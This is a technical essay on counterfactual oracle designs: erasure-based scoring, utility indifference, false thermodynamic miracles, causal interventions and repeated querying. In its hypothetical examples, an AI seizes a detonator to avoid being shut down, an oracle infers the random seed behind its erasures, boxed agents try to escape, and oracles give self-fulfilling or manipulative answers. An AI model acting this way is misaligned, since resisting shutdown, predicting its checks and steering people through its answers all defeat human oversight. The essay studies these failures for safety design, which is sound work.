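Anyone who reads x should therefore put the odds that the oracle produced it, rather than noise, at about a million to one. The odds are 999 to 1 before anyone sees the text. Seeing it multiplies them by about 1,049, because the oracle is that much more likely than noise to produce exactly x.

An answer that the oracle produces in the ordinary way has a systematic reason, meaning a cause or selection process that makes the answer more likely because of what it correlates with or brings about. If the premise is only that the answer is x, the oracle will assume such a reason exists and include everything this implies in its forecast.

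Suppose the oracle answers x only when it has found that a bank's books are bad. Given that the answer is x, the books are almost certainly bad, and the bank has a 50% chance of failing even before any depositor reacts. Given that noise produced x, the books are as likely to be bad as any other bank's, and the chance of failure is 6.8%. These match the earlier probabilities for seeing an answer and for setting it with Pearl's do-operator. The do-operator removes the arrows into a variable in a causal diagram. Overwriting the answer with noise physically removes the influences those arrows represent, as long as the noise is unrelated to everything else.

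Adding more noise wouldn't fix the simpler premise, because noise would have to replace about 99.9% of all answers to be as likely a source of x as the oracle. Longer answers would require even more noise, since each extra bit halves the chance that noise would produce that exact text. For a paragraph of sensible prose, that chance is effectively zero. The premise therefore has to be that noise produced x, and the oracle has to take this as given because it could never infer it from the text.

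This is also why the two uses of noise need different kinds of evidence. With random erasure, the answer goes unread in one round in 1,000, so the oracle can learn from what actually happens in those rounds. Noise would produce the particular answer x only about once in a billion rounds, which is too rare for developers to wait for, so an oracle that reasons about noise-written answers has to rely on its understanding of cause and effect.

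### Forecasts for answers the oracle might not give

LawZero, the organisation developing Bengio's Scientist AI, has published a design that comes close to the noise-written answer. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in training a component that estimates probabilities. If the component ignores the influence of its own forecasts, it will make systematic errors, but if it accounts for that influence, it may have an incentive to choose self-fulfilling forecasts.

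One proposed solution is to control how questions are phrased during training. The developers would ask the estimator how likely an event would be if it were to output some number q, and they would repeat this for different values of q. Each question would start with "I know you may give a different answer", to tell the estimator not to treat q as its own considered opinion, and so not to look for facts that would have led it to that opinion.

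Fornasiere and colleagues credit this approach to earlier work on oracles, citing *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*. They don't mention noise, and their question specifies the output without giving it a physical cause, which noise would provide. They say that getting the estimator to evaluate such hypothetical cases accurately is an open problem.

LawZero's more technical paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explains what a correct evaluation would require. Studying data changes only what a predictor believes, but releasing a prediction is an action that can change what happens next. The paper therefore treats a released prediction as an intervention, written with the do-operator, and requires that it affect only the predictor's beliefs about the future. When considering an announcement of 90%, the predictor may expect depositors to withdraw their money tomorrow,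 but it must not become more suspicious of the loans the bank made last year.

The paper also proposes two ways to teach this. Developers could include statements about interventions in the training data, for instance ones generated from small pieces of a causal model. They could also set up toy situations in which a prediction affects its outcome, and add the results to the data. If the system's real beliefs determine which predictions it announces in these situations, the results will mix the effect of the announcement with the effect of whatever led to it. Developers could avoid this by choosing the announced predictions at random.

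### Utility indifference

It isn't obvious how to get an AI to act on a premise it knows to be false. Armstrong's approach is to change what the AI wants and leave its beliefs alone. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with a problem unrelated to oracles. A person holds a detonator and will blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. An AI that wants to turn against them has a reason to seize the detonator first.

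If the AI doesn't care whether the explosives go off, seizing the detonator would only complicate its plan. It will probably skip that step, so the person can still destroy it. But it is hard to remove this one concern from a set of goals that nobody fully understands.

Armstrong uses a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, that has two outcomes. If X = 1, the explosives almost certainly go off, and if X = 0, they don't. Let u be the AI's original utility function, which assigns a number to every possible world according to how much the AI wants it. For any history leading up to X, let U₁ be the average utility of the worlds that follow if X = 1, and U₀ the average if X = 0. The AI gets a new utility function, v. This is the same as u if X = 0, and if X = 1 it is

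v = u − U₁ + U₀.

If u averages 100 without an explosion and 0 with one, the correction adds 100 to every world with an explosion, so both averages become 100. Under u, cutting the chance of an explosion from 99% to 1% would raise the AI's expected utility from 1 to 99. Under v, the expected utility is 100 in both cases, so the AI gains nothing by interfering. Armstrong proves more generally that, until X happens, an AI that maximises v makes the same decisions whatever the probability of X.

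He prefers a quantum measurement, or at least a coin toss in a chaotic environment, because the probability stays fixed and the AI can't work out the result early. If it learned early that X = 0 was impossible, it would have to calculate the average utility of a set of worlds with total probability zero, which means dividing zero by zero. A counterfactual oracle has the same problem if it becomes certain that nobody will erase its answer, because 𝔼(F | E) is undefined when P(E) = 0.

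Utility indifference is hard to apply because somebody has to sort possible worlds by their histories and calculate the averages. Armstrong thinks an AI would do this much better than people, but that leaving it to the AI could be dangerous. The counterfactual oracle's reward avoids this work, since it needs only a record of whether the erasure happened and, if it did, a score.

### False thermodynamic miracles

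Armstrong later extended utility indifference to make an AI act as if an event were almost certain, even though the AI correctly believes that the event is almost impossible. He imagined an AI that sends the signal ON down a wire through a noisy gas. The signal nearly always gets through, but very occasionally the random motion of the gas molecules overwrites it with a different signal. Armstrong calls this event a thermodynamic miracle.

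The AI's utility is a constant, C, if no miracle happens. If one does, its utility is u, which depends on what the AI does. For an action a, the expected utility is

P(no miracle) · C + P(miracle) · u(a).

Only the last factor depends on the action, so the AI chooses the action with the highest u, just as it would if the miracle were certain. Suppose a miracle has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and two actions would give utilities of 10 and 3 if it happened. Their expected utilities differ by only 7/2¹⁰⁰, but a perfect maximiser still picks the first action. One reader thought this would work only if C was very small. Another pointed out that C can be any size as long as it is the same for every action.

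That is true of a perfect maximiser, but real computers round their numbers. If C were 500, ordinary 64-bit arithmetic would round away the difference between the two actions. A learning system has a worse problem, because it would never experience a miracle and so would never get any feedback about u. The counterfactual oracle avoids the first problem by setting C to zero, and the second by using an event that does happen, with a probability of perhaps one in a thousand.

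Some critics said that this amounts to planting a false belief in the AI. Armstrong answered with the example of a coin. Developers could give an AI a prior belief that a fair coin lands heads two times in three, but the AI would correct this as it watched more tosses. If they instead doubled its reward for everything that happens after heads, it would act as if heads had a probability of two thirds. It would keep doing so even after learning that the true probability was one half, because evidence doesn't change what the AI is trying to get.

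The miracle is "false" because the AI keeps acting as if it had happened when it almost certainly hasn't. If the AI sees that ON has arrived intact, the only worlds that still affect its choice are those in which a fluctuation overwrote ON with an identical ON. Armstrong comes closest here to the noise-written answer. He applied the idea to a signal on a wire, but it rests on the same premise, that people received exactly the message that was sent and noise produced it.

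The choice of event also matters. In a related discussion, a commenter considered an agent whose utility counts only in worlds where nobody assassinated John F. Kennedy. As the agent learns more history, the worlds that count become very strange, with an enormous conspiracy to fake his death or unknown physics that would let the agent change the past. The agent might put great effort into looking for that physics. Noise that replaces an ON signal with an identical ON doesn't lead to such strange worlds, because afterwards everything looks the same as if the signal had got through.

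### Objections to an agent that ignores ordinary worlds

Another commenter worried about an oracle that acts as if noise had erased its message. If it found out that people had read the message anyway, it might act as if they had some other way of learning what it said, such as reading its mind. Armstrong replied that the oracle treats this as very unlikely until it has evidence for it, and so behaves as intended. Once it sees that people have read the message, it might behave differently, so its developers should shut it down before then.

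The shutdown matters more for long answers. Suppose people have the oracle's exact message even though an erasure has happened, and the chance of a hidden channel is one in a trillion. Noise would reproduce a 20-bit message about one time in a million, so it is by far the more likely explanation. For a 1,000-bit message, that chance falls to about 1 in 10³⁰¹, and a hidden channel becomes the more likely explanation. The oracle would then have a reason to consider how its words affect people.

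The designers also have to define the miracle precisely. One reader imagined a fluctuation that left the signal alone and hit the line just after the signal had passed. If that counted as a miracle, the AI would get its utility in a world where the signal had its normal effect, so it would no longer have to act as if sending the signal achieved nothing.

A more basic objection is that an agent of this kind will sacrifice anything in ordinary worlds for the slightest gain in a world with a miracle. Suppose an action would ruin the economy in ordinary worlds but raise the agent's utility from 10 to 10.01 in a world with a miracle. The agent would take it, because its utility in ordinary worlds is C whether the economy is ruined or healthy. The commenter who raised this objection thought such an agent would probably try to escape if it were boxed.

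The reply was that Armstrong's method is only a way to find out what an AI would do if it believed something false, was never meant to contain the AI, and makes it no more likely to try to escape. That may be true if the original AI was already dangerous, but the reply doesn't cover an AI whose original goals included the welfare of people in ordinary worlds. The modification would remove that restraint. Utility indifference changes the AI's preferences less. Its correction is the same for all worlds that share a history and an outcome of X, so the AI still prefers the better of these worlds, whereas the miracle version makes the AI value all ordinary worlds equally.

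Armstrong noted in 2010 that an AI able to rewrite its own goals might find other ways around the indifference. For example, it could keep the correction for X but assign a higher utility to turning against people in worlds where X never occurs.

The objection is weaker against an oracle that can only answer questions. To sacrifice the ordinary world, an agent needs an action that harms that world and gains it something in the world that counts. An oracle's only action is its answer, and nobody reads that answer in the rounds that count. The oracle would therefore gain nothing by wrecking the economy with a published forecast, but it would also gain nothing by avoiding the damage. If Alice asks for a written explanation and two versions would get the same score after an erasure, the reward gives the oracle no reason to prefer the harmless one, even if the other would start a run on the bank.

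## Can "no systematic reason" be defined?

The examples so far have used a coin or a burst of random bits as noise, neither of which has any connection to banks. The description of a systematic reason given so far guides intuition but can't be used in calculations. Designers need a more exact test to check a proposed erasure mechanism or write the condition into the oracle's instructions.

A definition has to rule out every connection between the answer and the world except the intended one. The unwanted connections include the bank's books, which influence both the answer and the outcome; the circumstances that determine which answers go unread; other copies of the oracle; and selection during training.

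The definition also has to leave the answer informative. Twenty random bits have no systematic reason behind them, but they don't help Alice. The oracle gives a useful answer because of the state of the books, which is a systematic reason. So the condition has to apply to something in the imagined situation rather than to the answer Alice reads. It can apply either to the event that hides the answer or to the process that writes the text people see.

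### Statistical independence

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the oracle reports 𝔼(F | E), assuming that F is independent of the oracle's answer once an erasure has happened. They describe 𝔼(F | E) as the expected value of F in a world where nobody ever saw the prediction. These two values are equal only if erasures are unrelated to the causes of F, which the assumption doesn't guarantee.

Suppose a factory makes 100 units a day, or none if there is a blackout. Blackouts have a probability of 1%, and they always erase the oracle's answer because the screen goes dead. (The scoring system has its own battery.) On other days, the designers' coin erases the answer with probability 0.1%. Alice asks how many units the factory will make tomorrow. Nobody at the factory reacts to forecasts, so the expected output is 99 whether or not anyone reads the answer. But the oracle learns only from erased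 rounds, for which

P(E) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099

P(no blackout | E) = 0.00099 / 0.01099 ≈ 0.09

𝔼(F | E) ≈ 0.09 × 100 = 9.

A well-trained oracle therefore answers 9. Its answer has no effect on the factory, so the condition in the proof holds, and the scoring rule works as intended. In erased rounds, answering 9 gives an average squared error of about 820, compared with about 8,900 for answering 99.

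The problem is worse because the designers' coin so rarely erases an answer. If the coin erased half of all answers, the oracle would answer 98, because most erasures would then happen on ordinary days. If the coin still erased only 0.1% of answers and blackouts were just as rare, it would answer 50. The earlier result that the erasure rate doesn't affect the best answer holds only when erasures are unrelated to what the question is about.

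Requiring E to be independent of F itself would exclude too much. The factory fails this test, as it should, but so does every case the design was meant for. For example, Armstrong and O'Rourke's fictional company with a baseline profit of 6 makes 6 on average if nobody reads the forecast and 7.8 if people do. Reading the forecast affects profit, so profit is correlated with erasure even when a fair coin decides the erasures.

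The designers need E to be independent of F₀, the value that F would take if nobody read the answer. The company meets this condition, since F₀ averages 6 however the coin lands. The factory fails it, since F₀ is 0 on blackout days, which are always erased. This is the right condition, but it is no longer purely statistical, because F₀ is counterfactual and observers see it only in erased rounds.

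An auditor who looked at the factory's records would find an average output of 9 after erasures and 100 after published answers. That could be because reading the forecast raises output by 91 units, or because blackouts both cut output and cause erasures. She could check whether erased and published rounds differed beforehand, for example in the load on the power grid, as medical researchers check that the groups in a trial were alike at the start. A difference would reveal a problem, but finding none wouldn't rule out a difference in a variable she hadn't checked.

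The designers can easily fix the factory example by rewarding the oracle only when their coin called for an erasure. Blackouts don't affect the coin, so the oracle then answers 99. But the designers need to know what causes erasures to do this, and they can't learn that from a table of correlations.

### Random to whom?

The erasure also has to be unpredictable to the oracle. Most computers generate random numbers with a pseudorandom number generator. Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes this as a deterministic function that appears random because it starts from an incidental detail, such as the time of execution or a number called a seed. Its output is unrelated to factories or banks, so it would pass a test of independence from F₀. But for a system that knows the program and the seed, every erasure has a probability of either 0 or 1.

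The oracle might be able to work out the seed. In Armstrong's version of the design, built from a sequence predictor, the history the oracle receives includes its past erasures. Suppose the seed is 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion sequences. If each round has a one-in-a-thousand chance of erasure, learning whether a round was erased gives about 0.0114 bits of information on average, so about 2,800 rounds give 32 bits, roughly enough to identify the seed. A system that knew the generator's program and could try all 4.3 billion seeds would then know every future erasure, just as if the designers had used a fixed schedule.

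Whether something counts as noise therefore depends on who is trying to predict it. Whether an event is independent of the outcome depends only on the event and the world, but the design also needs the event to be independent of everything the oracle knows or can calculate. A quantum measurement would meet this requirement if its results are unpredictable in principle, as standard quantum theory holds.

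### Setting the event from outside

Rewarding only the erasures called for by the coin worked because it removed the link from blackouts to the erasures that count. Pearl's do-operator does this in general. In the factory's causal graph, arrows run from blackouts to output and from blackouts to erasure. Writing do(E) deletes the arrow into erasure, so supposing that an erasure has happened no longer suggests a blackout:

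𝔼(F | do(E)) = 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99.

On this definition, an event happens for no systematic reason if something outside the model sets it. The erasure still has its effects, so a bank's depositors see no forecast and behave accordingly. The definition therefore allows reading to have an effect, which requiring E to be independent of F ruled out. When noise writes the answer, the corresponding premise is do(answer = x).

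Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* what can happen to a system that doesn't treat its own outputs this way. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize.

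Now the model has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, when the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Using do(box 1) prevents the error by removing the arrow from the prize's location to the choice, so the choice is no longer evidence about the location.

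An oracle that answers many questions can make the same mistake. If its records include its old forecasts, it might treat its own 90% for a bank last month as evidence of bad books. In the multi-round version of their problem, Ortega and colleagues have the system treat all its past outputs as interventions and everything it observed in reply as ordinary evidence, so that it learns from the effects of its outputs without treating the outputs themselves as evidence. They also show that developers can train a system to condition on data by using factual error signals, or to intervene on it by using counterfactual ones.

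But the do-operator gives the right result only if the causal graph is right. If somebody had rigged the boxes so that the prize always appears in whichever one is opened, the recordings would look the same, with each box opened half the time and a prize inside every time. Yet do(box 1) would now guarantee that the prize is in box 1. Similarly, if a bank usually fails after the oracle forecasts a 90% chance of failure, the records don't show whether the oracle detected bad books or the forecast started a run.

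Data can sometimes show which of two variables causes the other. Climenhaga, DesAutels and Ramsey (2021), in *Causal inference from noise*, imagine two computers that each display a number. Either the first computer sends double its number to the second, or the second sends half its number to the first. Occasionally, a glitch adds 1 to the number received or subtracts 1 from it. If the first computer shows 4 and the second shows 9, the first must be the source, because a glitch can turn double 4 into 9 but can't turn half of 9, which is 4.5, into 4.

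This works because the observer knows what kind of glitch to expect. Climenhaga and colleagues show that a similar asymmetry appears for most relationships with bell-shaped noise, even when the observer doesn't know the exact relationship beforehand. The main exception is a straight-line relationship in which the cause also follows a bell curve. Such methods might help an oracle learn parts of its causal graph without being given the arrows, but they rely on assumptions about the noise instead.

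### Modelling a world in which nobody reads the answer

The twin network of Everitt and colleagues represents the intervention in a diagram by making the score depend only on a second copy of the world in which nobody reads the answer. In the factory's case, the modeller simply stipulates that nobody reads it there. No erasure event is needed, so blackouts keep their normal probability of 1% and the best answer is 99.

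The twin network defines the answer the designers want, but they can't observe the second copy to score the oracle, so physical training still needs the coin. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* notes that causal diagrams are poorly suited to situations where one event determines the structure of another part of the graph. An erasure is such an event, because it determines whether there is an arrow from the answer to the world.

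According to Everitt and colleagues, an accurate causal diagram has a path of arrows from one variable to another exactly when changing the first from outside could affect the second. It must also account for correlations that don't come from one variable affecting the other. A modeller can leave out many details for simplicity, but not a common cause that makes two other variables correlate. A diagram of the factory without blackouts would show erasure and output as unrelated, and would not explain why the oracle kept answering 9.

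In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Koen Holtman moves the unread copy of the world into the oracle's software. He describes the oracle with two diagrams. One shows the "learning world", which is the real world, where the oracle displays answers on a screen and records what happens. A learning system uses this record to produce a function L, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and whatever is on the screen.

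The "planning world" starts from the current state and uses L to predict two steps ahead, with the screen blank throughout. (Holtman assumes for simplicity that every question is about the world two steps from now.) The oracle scores each possible answer against the predicted outcome, chooses the best one and displays it on the real screen.

Holtman uses causal models as specifications rather than theories. Suppose the rules of a game are to throw two dice and add the numbers, and a player throws two ones but records a score of 12. That score refutes the model if it is a theory about the game, but if the model is a specification, the player has broken the rules. The blank screen is part of the oracle's specification, so it doesn't matter that the real screen is never blank. But L still has to predict correctly how people would behave if it were blank.

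Since the real record contains no blank screens, Holtman suggests learning from occasions when the oracle was answering some other question. If the screen showed a rainfall forecast, for example, depositors learned nothing about their bank from it. This would provide plenty of data, but it could bring back a systematic reason. People are more likely to ask about a bank when they are worried about it, so the bank will have looked sounder than usual on days when they asked about rainfall. To correct for this, the learning system would need a model of why people ask the questions they do.

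### Treating released predictions as interventions

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* uses the do-operator for a situation in which people do read the prediction. Its notation has separate symbols for the system's own estimate, Q, and the prediction it releases, Q̃. With these, developers can ask for

Q(failure | books, do(Q̃ = 90%)),

the probability that the bank fails if the released forecast is 90%, even if the system's own estimate is 30%. Because setting Q̃ may change only beliefs about the future, the system avoids the mistake that the model made with the prize and the frog. The paper also requires that when Q̃ appears in simulated consequences used to update the system, no training signal flows back through Q̃ into Q.

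The division between past and future gives a simple rule for which arrows to cut. The system must still predict how people would respond to an announcement that nobody has ever made, so the paper requires every future variable to follow the same causal mechanism as some past variable. This assumption is reasonable for the laws of physics, but less secure for depositors reading forecasts from the first oracle they have had good reason to trust. Some formal work also remains, because the paper's language of statements doesn't yet include the do-operator.

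### What counts as a cause of the answer?

A correct causal graph doesn't determine where to intervene. *Part I* mentions David Heckerman and Ross Shachter's objection that the meaning of an intervention is sometimes unclear. For example, it is hard to say what intervening on a person's sex would mean. Heckerman and Shachter proposed representing the possible interventions as explicit decisions in the model.

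An oracle's answer is ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose the oracle writes a page explaining why a bank has a 30% chance of failing, and gives the number at the end. There are several things that do(answer = 90%) could mean:

- Noise overwrites only the number. The page argues for 30% and ends with 90%, and many depositors assume it is a misprint.
- Noise overwrites the whole page with a convincing argument for 90%. The depositors rush to withdraw their money.
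- Something changes the oracle's internal estimate to 90%, and the oracle writes the page itself. Its log file now contains the new estimate too, and so might its answers to related questions.

Each of these could give a different probability of failure. Everitt and colleagues note that modellers can usually merge several variables into one or split one into several. Often this changes only the level of detail, but here it changes the forecast. Designers who use noise-written answers would have to specify exactly which text the noise replaces. Overwriting everything that leaves the box is probably the clearest choice, because it matches a physical process and doesn't alter the oracle's beliefs.

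### A program that could not have answered differently

Suppose the oracle is a deterministic program that has calculated from the bank's books that the bank has a 30% chance of failing. What would have happened if the program had output 90%?

Changing the input can produce a different output, but then the bank has different books and may really be more likely to fail. Changing the program can too, but that could also change its answers about other banks, and many different programs would output 90% here. If the program and the input both stay the same, a different output would require the same calculation to have a different result, as if 7 × 8 were 54.

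A supposition of this kind is called a logical counterfactual. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so if we can prove that the program outputs 30%, we can also prove both that the bank will fail if the program outputs 90% and that the bank will survive if the program outputs 90%. Both statements are technically true, but neither helps with forecasting. Researchers have no generally accepted theory of how to evaluate logical counterfactuals.

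The same problem arises in probability theory. Ortega and colleagues note that conditioning and intervening give the same prediction when the system already knows everything its action depended on, because the action then provides no further evidence. An oracle knows its own inputs, but it cannot condition on having answered 90%, because that answer has probability zero given those inputs and the calculation would require dividing by zero.

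People have this problem too. If the laws of physics are deterministic and a trader is going to sell her shares, then in any world with the same past where she keeps them, her brain breaks those laws. Yet when she considers keeping them, she assumes physics will work as usual.

A counterfactual oracle can largely avoid the question. With random erasure, only the coin varies, and the answer is whatever the program calculates. If noise writes the answer, the program still calculates 30%, but the screen shows 90%. Separating Q from Q̃ does the same in theory. Holtman's planning world also avoids the question, because it contains no learned model of the oracle's own decision procedure and sets the screen to blank.

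All of these approaches assume that the program's output matters only through this one screen. If another machine runs the same program on the same input, overwriting the first screen does not change the second machine's answer of 30%. Working out what would happen if the program itself gave a different answer would still require a theory of logical counterfactuals.

### Does sampling supply the missing noise?

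A language model's output is usually partly random. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), samples one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same model with the same prompt might answer "30%" almost every time and "90%" once in a thousand tries.

This seems to provide the noise that a deterministic program lacks. If the model answers 90%, the random draw could have come out differently. The draw gives no further evidence about the bank's books to anyone who already knows the model and its prompt. An unusual sample would then be a naturally occurring noise-written answer, and we could suppose that it happened without contradicting anything.

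However, the sampling normally relies on a pseudorandom generator, which is deterministic once seeded. Researchers disagree about how to treat the generator when they ask what a model would have written given a different prompt. Beckers distinguishes a literal interpretation, which includes the generator and its seed, from an idealised one, which treats each token as truly random.

He prefers the idealised interpretation because the literal one depends on irrelevant details. Suppose a model takes its seed from the clock, and someone runs it on a Tuesday. Under the literal interpretation, its most likely output for a different prompt could change completely if we also suppose it was Wednesday. Under the idealised interpretation, we can find a counterfactual output by running the model again with the new prompt, and the original output has no bearing on the result.

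Beckers writes that Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues (both 2025) think running the model again is not enough. They instead keep the sampling noise fixed, using the Gumbel-max trick. The program adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. To find the counterfactual output, it changes the prompt but reuses the same random numbers. This requires access to the sampling process, which the most popular commercial models don't provide.

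With this method, the new output tends to stay close to the original. More precisely, it satisfies counterfactual stability, which means that the output can change from y to another value only if changing the prompt multiplies that value's probability by a larger factor than y's.

Beckers shows how much this matters with a model that picks a number from 1 to 1,000, each equally likely, whichever of two prompts it receives. Suppose it picks 1 in response to the first prompt. Counterfactual stability implies that it would certainly have picked 1 in response to the second prompt too. If we run the model again with the second prompt, the chance that it picks 1 is one in a thousand.

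Observed probabilities can't determine how the noise works. Suppose a model answers yes to prompt A 20% of the time and to prompt B 40% of the time, and it has just answered yes to A. What would it have answered to B? Two possible ways for the noise to produce these probabilities are:

| Answers produced by the noise | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both prompts | 0% | 20% |
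| Yes to A only | 20% | 0% |
| Yes to B only | 40% | 20% |
| No to both prompts | 40% | 60% |

The model would certainly have answered no to B in the first case and yes in the second. Running it again gives a 40% chance of yes. *Part I* reports a more general version of this concern from the statistician Philip Dawid, who argued that deterministic causal models force people to specify relationships they may know nothing about, and that those relationships can affect the answers to counterfactual questions.

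Beckers thinks the best method depends on the purpose. Keeping outputs close together can reduce the number of samples needed to compare several language models, but it doesn't help find a small change to a prompt that would have led to a very different output. He also shows that one can require counterfactual stability without fixing the noise, and that the Gumbel method adds biases. In one example, the Gumbel method gives an output a probability of 65%, while his method gives it 60% and still satisfies counterfactual stability.

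The dispute matters more for questions about the past than for the forecasts a counterfactual oracle makes, as a dice example of Holtman's shows. A player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. In the counterfactual game, the red die has a 6 on every side. Holtman gives the probability that the counterfactual total is higher than the real one as 5/6, which is correct if the green die shows the same number in both games. If the player throws the green die again for the counterfactual game, the probability is 20/27, or about 74%. But the average counterfactual total is 9.5 either way.

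A counterfactual oracle reports an average, like the 9.5, for the world in which nobody reads its answer. It doesn't need to match chance events in that world with chance events in ours. Someone who asks whether a bank that failed last week would have survived without the forecast has to match these events, and the answer may depend on how they match them.

### Algorithmic randomness

The theory of computation has a definition of randomness that doesn't involve causes or probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A string is algorithmically random if no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. This seems close to "no systematic reason", since any pattern in the string would allow a shorter description.

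The idea helps in judging a long record of erasures. A million rounds with a one-in-a-thousand chance of erasure contain about 11,400 bits of information on average. A record from a true random source almost certainly has no description much shorter than that. If a generator with a 32-bit seed produced the record, a program could reproduce it from the seed, the generator's code and the number of rounds. The record's low complexity would expose the generator even if its output passed the usual statistical tests.

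No program can calculate the complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search for the first string with a complexity of more than a million bits, and print that string. The short program would then be a description of the string in fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Designers might find a short description of a generator's output, which would prove that the generator isn't random, but failing to find one wouldn't prove that it is.

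If blackouts happen unpredictably, the record of erasures can be algorithmically random, but the oracle will still answer 9. The problem is how erasures relate to the factory's output, which the complexity of the erasure record doesn't measure.

Applying the definition to the answers themselves creates more problems. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Switching between two languages changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed amount. That amount matters little for very long strings, but it can exceed the length of a 20-bit answer. Someone could design a language in which a particular 20-bit answer has a program one bit long.

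Most useful answers also fail the test, because English sentences contain many regularities that make them easy to compress. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length can be shortened by more than ten bits. Requiring an answer to be algorithmically random would therefore rule out almost everything that Alice could read.

It would also allow some answers that have an obvious systematic reason. Suppose a bank protects its vault with a random 1,000-bit key, and the oracle publishes the key so that somebody will rob the bank. The key is algorithmically random, but the oracle chose it for its effects. A very simple pattern can also arise without any systematic reason, since a fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts.

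A stricter definition could require a string to have no short description even for a program with access to all the facts about the world. This would exclude the vault key, because the program could copy it from the bank's records. But it would also exclude informative answers, because an answer can only be informative if it has something in common with the world it describes.

### Comparing the definitions

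Intervention comes closest to what the designers need. It gives the right answer for the factory and lets the oracle give informative answers, but somebody has to supply the causal graph.

| Definition | Oracle's answer for the factory | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Statistical independence** | 9 if F only has to be independent of the answer after an erasure | Knowing what would have happened in published rounds if nobody had read the answer; an event the oracle can't predict | Requiring E to be independent of F excludes blackouts, but also every case where reading the answer has an effect |
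| **Intervention** | 99 | A correct causal graph and a decision about exactly what to set | No clear meaning for a different output from the same deterministic program and input |
| **Algorithmic randomness** | 9 if blackouts are unpredictable | The length of the shortest program, which no general method can compute | Excludes most useful answers and allows a stolen vault key |

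## Can other oracles or future AIs influence an answer that nobody reads?

Erasing an oracle's answer doesn't stop people from consulting another oracle, or from building a more dangerous AI before the outcome is known and the answer can be scored. A counterfactual oracle forecasts what happens after its answer is erased, so these other systems can affect that answer even if the oracle's only goal is accuracy.

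### Asking again after an erasure

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased. Alice wants to know what F would be if neither oracle had any influence, which is 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), where E₁ and E₂ are the erasures of the first and second oracles' answers. But the first oracle gets a score whenever E₁ happens, so it reports 𝔼(F | E₁). If Alice always asks again, she will have read the second oracle's answer in nearly all the rounds where E₁ happens.

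The bank whose self-consistent forecasts were 10%, 60% and 90% fails with probability 30% if depositors see no forecast, and 24.6% if they see a forecast of 30%. Suppose Alice publishes any forecast she reads, and will ask a second oracle but not a third. The second oracle gets a score only if depositors have seen neither forecast, so it answers 30%. The first oracle can work out that Alice will almost certainly publish this 30% if an erasure hides its own answer, so it answers 24.6%.

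The first oracle answers 19.5% if Alice is willing to ask three times, and 15.5% if she is willing to ask four times. Each extra attempt applies the bank's reaction curve to the forecast once more, and the answers approach 10%. If the chance of failure without a forecast were 65%, the same curve would make the answers rise towards 90% instead. Heitzig mentions people doing this on purpose, by querying an oracle repeatedly until they reach a self-consistent forecast.

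If Alice never gives up, there is no last oracle to tie the sequence to a world without forecasts. Every oracle is then in the same position. If they all answer o, and each answer has a chance ε of erasure, then

o = (1 − ε) · f(o) + ε · o,

which simplifies to o = f(o). The only requirement left is that the answer be self-consistent, so 10%, 60% and 90% all qualify, and the erasures have achieved nothing.

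One reader of Armstrong's proposal doubted that asking again does any harm. His example was a person who will succeed unless somebody tells her she will fail. The last oracle predicts success, so the one before it does too, and she succeeds whichever answer she reads. He is right about this example, but only because hearing an honest forecast doesn't change the result. Suppose instead that an election favourite will win unless a forecast of victory keeps her supporters at home. The last oracle predicts a win. The oracle before it predicts a loss, because the public will have heard the forecast of a win. An oracle before that would predict a win again, so the forecast depends on how many times Alice is willing to ask.

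The same reader also noted that asking again gains little, because Alice could make erasures rarer instead. One attempt with a one-in-a-million chance of erasure leaves her without an answer as often as two attempts with a one-in-a-thousand chance each. But the oracle then gets a score only once in a million rounds.

### What the remedies cost

Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule against asking again is simple, but it may leave Alice without an answer until the value of F is known, and it will be hardest to follow when she most needs the answer. The rule also has to cover reworded versions of the question and colleagues who have their own oracles.

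A commenter suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers will also be erased, so that Alice could ask as often as she liked. Armstrong replied that this would make every answer depend on a very improbable world, in which Alice would probably behave strangely out of frustration. If each answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being erased, the probability of five erasures in a row is one in 10¹⁵. After five blank screens, Alice might decide that the machine was broken and send accountants to the bank, and the depositors might notice. The oracle would be forecasting the results of these events. Armstrong preferred to limit repeated questions.

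A related suggestion is to have the oracle assume that nobody can ever read any oracle's answers. A second oracle would then be no more useful than the first, so people would have no reason to consult or build one. Such a world would also be calmer than one with five unlucky erasures. But developers can train an oracle on this assumption only if they sometimes make it true. For example, they could toss one coin each morning and, if it calls for an erasure, keep every oracle's screen blank until the questions are settled.

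Some proposals depend on asking further questions after an erasure. Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. One idea from the discussion was to have the oracle predict how a person would answer a hard question if the person could ask the oracle smaller questions. Another participant pointed out that the oracle could achieve perfect but useless predictions by answering every question with a convincing argument for giving that same argument as the answer. The person would read the argument in reply to a smaller question, be persuaded, and write it down, making the prediction correct.

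The oracle could instead get a reward only if erasures also hid the answers to all the smaller questions. But then the person would have to do all the work unaided in the rounds that count. If every question leads to two smaller ones and the process goes ten levels deep, the person would have to answer 1,023 questions.

### Oracles with separate coins

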